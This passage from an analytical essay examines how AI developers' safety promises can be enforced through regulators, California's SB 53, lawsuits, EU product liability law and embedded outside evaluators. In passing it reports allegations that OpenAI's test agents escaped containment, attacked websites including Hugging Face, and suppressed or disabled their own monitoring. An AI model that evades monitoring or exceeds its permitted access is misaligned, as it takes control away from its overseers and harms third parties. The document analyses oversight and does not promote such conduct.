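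- **Ofcom**, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. In February it explained that it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok chatbot for creating such images, because the law doesn't cover every kind of chatbot.
- **The Irish and British privacy regulators** opened investigations in February into how X had handled people's data. The British one also covers xAI.
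- **California's Attorney General** sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop. Such a letter threatens legal action but isn't itself a court order.
- **Indonesia** blocked Grok and then restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing steps against misuse. Officials called the decision conditional and warned that they could block it again.

Indonesia's arrangement was informal, but X stood to lose a product immediately if officials decided it had broken its word. The investigations carried no such threat at the start. They may produce more durable duties, but opening one doesn't oblige X to keep any particular safeguard. Ofcom's difficulty also matters because reporters who tested X's limits could still get the images from the standalone chatbot.

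### The UK regulator's ten companies

On 8 October 2026 the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the changes include clearer information about how companies use personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

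The phrase "made, or committed to make" in the announcement covers both finished work and promises. The ICO says it is monitoring progress. A list of each company's commitments and deadlines would let others monitor it too.

The ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, called the ten companies' promises "real commitments", according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). As announced, however, they are voluntary, and the ICO didn't describe them as formal undertakings or attach a penalty for breaking them. Data protection law still binds all ten companies, and the ICO can order a company to comply with it or fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO can therefore act against a company for dropping a promised change only if the law already required that change.

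It is often uncertain whether the law requires the repairs a company has promised. DIGIT reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) acknowledges that current ways of training AI models make it technically difficult to comply with UK law, and is raising the problem with the government. A company could argue that it had offered more than the law requires, and the ICO would then have to prove otherwise before it could enforce anything.

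The ICO has reasons to engage with companies informally. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), it credits this approach with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including pauses in data processing until companies could meet their obligations. Such pauses can happen quickly, but they can also be temporary. In June 2024, Meta paused plans to train AI on British users' posts after the ICO raised concerns. Three months later, it announced that it would go ahead, with a simpler way for people to object. That was an improvement for users, but Meta decided when to end the pause, and the ICO made clear that it hadn't approved the new plan.

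| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | What a breach can cost | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC administrative order | The FTC, through a federal court | Up to $53,088 per violation, or per day if it continues | Normally after 20 years, or earlier if the FTC cancels it |
| TikTok Lite commitments | The European Commission | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover, plus possible daily penalties | No end date |
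| Commitments under Article 93(3) | The European Commission | A reopened case, with no fine expressly listed for the breach itself | The article sets no term |
| X's undertaking over Grok's training data | The Irish regulator, through the High Court | Punishment for contempt, if the undertaking still has the force of a promise to the court | No end date |
| The ten companies' commitments to the ICO | Nobody, unless the law also requires the change | Nothing for the broken promise alone | Whenever the company changes its mind |

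The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. It asked for evidence on AI agents by 20 November, and has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and deployments. The code could explain what data protection law's general duties mean for a company that trains or tests a model. The ICO could then compare each company's October promises with the code, and use its existing powers if a company had abandoned a change that the law requires.

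## Suing over broken safety promises

The ten developers' commitments to the ICO carry no penalty of their own. But consumer protection agencies, state attorneys general and sometimes customers can sue a company that misleads the public, and a voluntary safety statement can be used as evidence.

A company can break a promise without having misled anyone. Suppose a developer announces in August that it will monitor every test of its models, does so all winter and quietly stops in March. If the company meant what it said in August, the announcement was honest. Anyone who wants to sue over the change needs something more, such as a web page that still describes the monitoring in April, or an email showing that managers never meant to keep it going. "We monitor every test" is easier to challenge than "We will monitor every test" because it is either true or false on the day the company publishes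 it.

A customer might sue for breach of contract instead, but safety announcements are rarely part of a contract, and terms of service usually let the company change its product.

### What counts as deception

In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC said that to prove deception it must show a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. Its plain-language guidance explains "material" as important to a consumer's decision to buy or use the product. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It has treated failure to perform promised services as deceptive.

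Vague safety promises escape deception law because they don't give a reasonable person any definite belief that could turn out to be false. The FTC generally doesn't pursue "puffery", meaning boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. A company that claims to put safety at the heart of everything it does has told its customers almost nothing. If it claims that staff pause a test whenever they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, a single alert log could prove the claim false. A company therefore takes on more risk under deception law when it makes a more useful promise.

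Materiality is also a problem for promises about internal safeguards, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer isolates unreleased models. The FTC does presume that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. A company could still argue that its customers never cared about the claim, particularly if the people it harmed weren't customers.

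### SB 53 and a company's own framework

California's SB 53 avoids some of these problems. Its incident reporting rules are narrow, but it also requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages risks from using its own models internally. If the company doesn't follow its framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation without showing that anybody was misled.

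OpenAI would be breaking the law if it put its 30-minute rule in that framework and then ignored it, but the duty to comply doesn't cover a rule that appears only in a blog post. So the law can make a promised repair binding, but the company decides whether to include it in the framework.

OpenAI could also lawfully remove the 30-minute rule from its framework, provided it did so openly. Under the text the California Legislature passed, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which nobody has to approve. Putting the rule in the framework is still better than announcing it in a blog post, because outsiders would learn of its removal and could object.

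SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they manage those risks. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks either. Neither rule applies if the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who wrongly announced that monitoring was running might be protected if engineers had just confirmed it, but probably not if nobody had checked.

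Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. Legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. They also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

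A dispute in February 2026 showed how much depends on a framework's wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. They disagreed about whether those safeguards applied to any model with strong hacking abilities or, as OpenAI preferred to read it, only to one that could also work independently for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies.

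Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear. He accused OpenAI of calling it ambiguous to avoid admitting a breach. Whoever was right, a company that writes its own rules and chooses its own tests has a considerable advantage in such an argument. The state may also struggle to find out what happened. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

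### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older bodies of law. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and courts have applied it to hazards including polluted air and lead paint.

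Much of the case concerns the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. California alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while it removed safeguards from its experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies, including the Preparedness Framework, its published rules for managing severe risks, according to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted article *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The article reports an allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring the framework called for.

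California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. The gap doesn't prove deception, because companies have no general duty to publish every incident. It would help California most if OpenAI had implied that the 27 were all or nearly all of the incidents. OpenAI might answer that many of the others were trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without the details.

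The state says it has struggled to get those details. It served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the allegation as one of stonewalling. A lawsuit gives the state another way to demand the records, because a judge can order a party to hand over evidence and penalise it for refusing.

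California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty could depend far more on how the judge counts violations than on the $2,500 figure. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

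Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He added, "We take misalignment seriously." Statements of this kind are hard to challenge under deception law.

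Those voluntary repairs could help OpenAI avoid a binding order. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so California courts generally won't grant one if the conduct has stopped and is unlikely to resume. OpenAI can present its August safeguards as evidence that the danger has passed. But according to Boone, the state cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Headwaters Wire adds an allegation that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. A judge who found that OpenAI adopted and ended safeguards this quickly might be less willing to rely on its word.

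If California wins, the order's usefulness will depend on its wording. Courts are reluctant to order a company simply to obey the law or act safely, because nobody can tell in advance what would breach such an order. An order to run specified monitoring on every test of a model above a certain capability would be much easier to enforce. Disobeying it would be contempt of court, and only a court could change it.

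### Why California might not have relied on SB 53's penalties

The alleged failure to follow the Preparedness Framework resembles conduct that SB 53 penalises. Yet California is reportedly seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalties of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's $1 million. The likely reasons below are inferences from the laws, not Bonta's own explanation.

| | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance | SB 53 |
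|---|---|---|---|
| What the state has to show | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | A breach of the framework, a false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, or a missing report or document |
| Civil penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Orders to change conduct | Yes, by injunction | Yes, by requiring the defendant to remove the nuisance | None in the penalty clause |
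| Private suits | Yes, by people who have lost money or property | Yes, by people with a special injury | No, except by whistleblowers who suffer retaliation |

The remedy is probably the most important reason. SB 53's enforcement clause provides for fines, but California wants OpenAI to change how it tests models. OpenAI could pay a $1 million fine, or even several, and still choose not to change its testing.

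SB 53 is also limited to catastrophic risk, and state officials had already concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework is still possible, because the duty to comply with the framework has no such threshold. But OpenAI could dispute whether the relevant passage applied to these tests, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the older laws, the state can rely on a wider range of public statements and harms, and on conduct from before SB 53 took effect in January.

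California may not have had to choose between these laws. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates almost any other statute, so the state may be able to base an unfair competition claim on a breach of SB 53. SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws. If OpenAI's records show a clear breach of its framework, the Attorney General could also seek the larger penalties later.

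Suing under the older laws is also risky, especially under nuisance law, which gives judges so much discretion that outcomes are hard to predict. California's courts held paint companies responsible for lead in old homes, while Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. OpenAI can argue that a hacked company suffered a private injury and that the public lost nothing it held in common. California answers that the same testing practices endanger any computer connected to the internet.

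### The FTC's investigation and other states' suits

The FTC has also begun asking whether AI developers' conduct broke consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that started in the summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has acknowledged that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

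The FTC can bring a case without a broken promise, because it can also act against unfair practices. Its guidance defines these as practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Unfairness fits an escaped agent better than deception does, because someone whose data the agent copies from another company's server has probably never read the developer's safety page and had no way to avoid the harm. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury, which could be hard if the incident caused little visible damage.

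An FTC subpoena doesn't require either company to keep a safeguard, and the investigation may end without a case. The most direct way for the agency to make a repair enforceable would be a consent order. But the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr after a year, so even a strong order might depend on who runs the agency.

States can sue without the federal government. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT when California filed its case, according to Boone. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. The Florida Attorney General is asking the court to stop the alleged practices in Florida and to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability could be a stronger incentive than the fine, because a company can't absorb all of it as a business expense. But a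 Florida injunction about how ChatGPT interacts with children wouldn't determine how OpenAI tests its models in California.

### What private suits can change

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with its chatbots. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She sought damages, and she also wanted to prevent the product from harming other children and to stop the company from using her son's data to train it.

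In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because they argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she accepted that the app could count as a product in claims about design defects. The ruling made it easier for other families to sue over how a chatbot works as well as what a company has said about it.

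The case never reached a verdict. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it, along with similar cases from families in other states. They didn't disclose the terms, so the public can't tell whether the settlement requires changes to the product. Character.AI had announced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s more than two months earlier, so the ban isn't evidence of the settlement's terms, although the lawsuits were surely one reason for it.

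The settlement's secrecy matters especially now that the company is bankrupt. If a new owner lifted the chat ban, parents who weren't part of the case couldn't know whether the settlement forbade that, and normally couldn't enforce the settlement even if they knew. Garcia could enforce any promise made to her, at least against the company that made it. A court judgment with the same terms would have been public, but Garcia would have had to risk losing at trial to get one.

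*Raine v. OpenAI* is more explicit about repairs. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT built a relationship with him while drawing him away from people who could have supported him. They also allege that in the year before he died, OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about suicide.

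The Raines asked for damages and an injunction requiring changes at OpenAI, including age verification, parental controls, alerts to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and refusals that users can't get around. They also asked for an independent monitor to audit OpenAI's compliance every quarter. Few documents about AI incidents come closer to an enforceable repair, because most of the changes are specific and the monitor would check whether OpenAI was making them.

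OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Parents can see and try the controls, but OpenAI adopted them voluntarily, so it can change them without asking the Raines or a judge. The controls may also weaken the Raines' case for a court order requiring them, for the same reason that OpenAI's August safeguards may weaken California's case.

The case appears unresolved. California's courts have been coordinating similar suits against OpenAI, which the National Law Review describes as part of a growing wave of product liability claims over language models. Coordination saves judges from deciding the same questions repeatedly, though individual families may wait longer. AI developers may argue that the usual test for a defective design doesn't fit, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a specific piece of programming. That argument seems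 weaker for the Raines' list, because a judge can decide whether the product should have had age checks without knowing why a model produced a sentence.

Other claimants want courts to change products too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a case in which a woman suing under the name Doe alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She wants an injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT. A judge would have to decide where sympathetic conversation ends and therapy begins, and an order that left this unclear would be almost as hard to enforce as a vague promise.

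On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that no reliable method exists for controlling frontier AI systems. Under that law, private claimants can get an injunction but not civil penalties, and they must first show that they lost money or property. Since 2023, an advocacy group in California has been able to count staff time diverted to dealing with the challenged practice as such a loss. Even if the four groups can show a loss, their main argument makes a repair difficult to specify. If no known safeguard works, a judge could order the companies to stop certain work but could hardly order them to make it safe.

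### Compensation in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless or broke a promise.

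Claimants often could not prove that an AI system was defective without the developer's records. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

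The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI. A model that escapes during an internal test also may not count as a product on the market. The directive is much better suited to a claim by a teenager harmed by a chatbot.

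Under the directive, manufacturers normally aren't liable for defects that appeared only after a product went on the market. They can't use this defence when the software is within their control and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If a company added a safeguard to its chatbot after a child was hurt, then removed it a year later, it could be liable if the removal made the chatbot defective and another child was hurt, even if the chatbot was safe at launch.

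The directive still gives nobody a right to have the safeguard restored. Payment ends the claimant's case, and the company may decide that occasional compensation costs less than losing users to a safer but more restrictive product, especially if it has insurance. For example, a fix might cost €20 million a year in lost revenue, while ten claims of €200,000 would cost €2 million in total. Compensation is valuable in itself, and large or numerous claims can change a company's decision. But most of the people who would benefit from a repair haven't been hurt yet, so they have nothing to claim.

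### Would companies promise less?

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to weaken the promise. SB 53 adds to this pressure by penalising developers for breaching their own frameworks while setting no minimum standard for most of what the frameworks contain. The 30-minute rule would expose OpenAI to penalties that a promise to "respond promptly" would not. Candour about risks can also be used against a company in court. The four nonprofits that sued in November support their case with the companies' own warnings, including a statement to investors in which Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

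Companies would probably word their safety promises more vaguely if they could be sued for breaking them, but they may not make firm promises without that threat either. The 2023 White House commitments carried no penalty, yet vagueness was one of their main faults. A detailed promise that nobody can enforce may also do some harm if officials rely on it and leave a gap in the law. In that case, the public would lose less than it seems if companies stopped making such promises.

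SB 53 limits how much a company can weaken its safety promises, because a large developer must publish a framework that addresses all ten required subjects. Legislators could also require specific contents, such as deadlines for responding to alerts. Companies could still compete or improve above that minimum, but they could not avoid the duty by writing less in their frameworks. However, a detailed legal minimum may become outdated, or may require every developer to use a method that suits only some of them.

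A related worry is that fixing a product looks like admitting it was unsafe. Under Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the earlier injury less likely. If OpenAI adds an age check after a child is harmed, the family can't tell a federal jury that the new check proves the old product was defective. The rule exists partly because people often make improvements even when they weren't negligent, and partly because the law shouldn't discourage them from doing so.

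The protection doesn't stop a claimant from using the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. Many courts also distinguish between the repair and the investigation that led to it, so an incident report in which the company admits monitoring wasn't running may be admissible even though the new monitoring isn't. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness. The Raines' case is in a California court and includes such claims, so OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT might be admissible there.

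The EU takes a middle position. Under the revised directive, courts consider recalls and other safety interventions when deciding whether a product was defective, but they can't find a defect solely because a better version came out later.

Rule 407 also doesn't protect a company that abandons its repair. The rule covers measures taken after the injury being sued over. If a company adds a safeguard after one accident and removes it before someone else is hurt, the safeguard came before the second injury. The second claimant can generally use it to show that the company knew about the danger, had a workable precaution and gave it up.

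## Who checks that a promised fix was made

If a company abandons a safeguard, a claimant can use that against it only after finding out. Regulators and courts also have to find out that a company has disobeyed their orders before they can act. The people who might tell them differ in how much they can see, how much they depend on the company, what they may publish, and whether anyone has to respond to them.

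| Checker | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish | Power to compel a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer under Meta's housing settlement | Data behind the agreed measure | Chosen jointly by Meta and the government | Public reports | Strong: a court stood behind the targets |
| Auditor under New York City's hiring law | Data on the tool's results | No stake in the tool, but hired by the employer or vendor | The employer must publish a summary | None |
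| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Unpaid by Anthropic, but there at its invitation | Yes, after redactions | None |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Limited to agreed topics | OpenAI agrees the scope | Yes, after redactions and possible delays | None, though they can take disputes to a board committee |
| Journalists and outside researchers | Released products | High | High | Publicity only |
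| Incident databases | Press reports and public submissions | High | High | None |
| Employees | Whatever their job lets them see | They depend on the company for their pay | Limited | They can prompt an official inquiry |
| US accident investigators | A legal right to evidence | A separate federal agency | High | A written reply, but only from the Transportation Department |

The reviewer at Meta did well on all four, but checked only one system.

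### Meta's housing ads

In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in housing advertising. A landlord could ask Facebook to show an ad to everyone in a city, but Meta's software still chose which of those people saw it. The department alleged that race and sex influenced the choice, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled the same day. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreed to drop one targeting tool and build a system to reduce race and sex disparities in who saw housing ads.

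When Meta and the Justice Department settled, nobody had worked out how to measure success. The settlement gave them until December 2022 to agree on a measure, and the department could take the case back to court if it thought Meta's new system inadequate. They announced the result in January 2023. While an ad runs, Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the sex and estimated race or ethnicity of the people who have seen it with those of everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts the ad's bids to narrow any gap. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and the permitted gap is ten percentage points, women must account for 40–60% of the times the ad appears. By the end of 2023, Meta had to stay within that gap for sex on 91.7% of the ads covered by the settlement, and for estimated race or ethnicity on 81%.

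Guidehouse, a consulting firm that both sides had chosen, verified Meta's figures and found that Meta was meeting the targets. If Meta had refused to hand over information that Guidehouse needed, the court could have settled the dispute.

The settlement scheduled the court's supervision to end on 27 June 2026, four years after it began. Meta still has to obey the Fair Housing Act, but after that date the settlement doesn't require it to meet the targets or show its figures to a reviewer. If Meta weakened the system now, somebody would have to notice the disparities and prove discrimination from the beginning.

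There is also some doubt about how much the repair achieved under court supervision. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system with real ads. The system reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it counted how often an ad appeared, not how many people saw it, and Meta could close a gap by showing the ad less to the group that had been seeing it more. Guidehouse's job was to verify the agreed measure, so it could correctly report full compliance even though the measure had serious flaws. The researchers needed only the tools available to any advertiser, so someone else could repeat their tests now that official supervision has ended.

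### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires audits for a similar kind of disparity but sets no target. An employer can't use an automated hiring tool covered by the law unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. For each group, the auditor divides the share of people the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer must publish a summary of the ratios and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

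The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can publish the same ratio next year. Federal guidelines have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. A rejected candidate might use the published figure in a discrimination case, but would have to win the case before anyone had to change the tool.

Employers haven't reliably disclosed even this much. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The study couldn't determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. The city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors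 reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025.

The city could add a required ratio and a deadline, as Meta's settlement did. The requirement would need careful drafting, because an employer might reach the ratio by selecting fewer men, which wouldn't help any woman get a job. But without a duty to act on the findings, an audit leads to disclosure at most. The same could easily be true of audits by the external auditors that six companies are due to hire by 31 December under the White House accord.

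### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which their role would include checking "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and reporting incidents. If Anthropic keeps to that description, the evaluators will check whether it does what it promised.

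Anthropic announced the first step on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. It doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

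Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

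Two METR reports from 5 November give some idea of how outside checking works in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said publicly that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, which is much broader than the categories announced in October, so the assessment may have run under different terms.

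Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

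Redactions would probably do less damage to a report about a repair. Readers mainly need to know whether the safeguard is running, and METR could tell them without printing the logs. But they would have to trust METR, and Gyges doesn't, arguing that it has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The public disagreement over the warning threshold suggests that METR doesn't simply protect the company it checks, although calling a breach "plausible" is milder than reporting that Anthropic had dropped a safeguard it promised.

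Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He wrote a month before the company announced the terms, but they don't address this objection. No law requires Anthropic to host METR, and the White House accord, which Anthropic cites as one reason for the arrangement, is also voluntary.

METR has done some follow-up. Earlier in 2026 it reviewed another of Anthropic's risk reports, then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make those changes in the public version, and promised to publish another review if the revision materially affected its opinion. Correcting a document is a modest repair, but readers could compare the criticism with the correction. Neither of the November reports allows a similar comparison for the changes Anthropic made to its tests after one of its models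 applied for visas.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
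| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring | The first assessment covers that one run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the arrangements fall short of the pledge, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program;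 researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays before publication. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights are valuable because an outsider reading a report with gaps can at least tell whether the company caused them.

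Transluce's restriction on internal models is more troubling. OpenAI described the more capable of the models that broke into Hugging Face as unreleased. An assessor with the same restriction might therefore learn that a safeguard on such a model had failed and be unable to tell the public. The complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require a repair, but outsiders could not see whether it had required one.

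NPR also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore be involved even if an engineer wanted to tell Apollo privately that the 30-minute rule had lapsed.

The pilots run for fixed periods. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. A safeguard announced in August could pass inspection in January and lapse in June, when there may be no assessor on site.

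Short visits can still be useful. Outside testing found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened its coverage.

### What a repeat test can show

Journalists and researchers without special access can test what a company has released, as Reuters did with Grok. The obvious method is to try to reproduce the original failure. If it happens again, the result is hard to dispute, because even one altered photograph shows that a block on altering photographs is incomplete.

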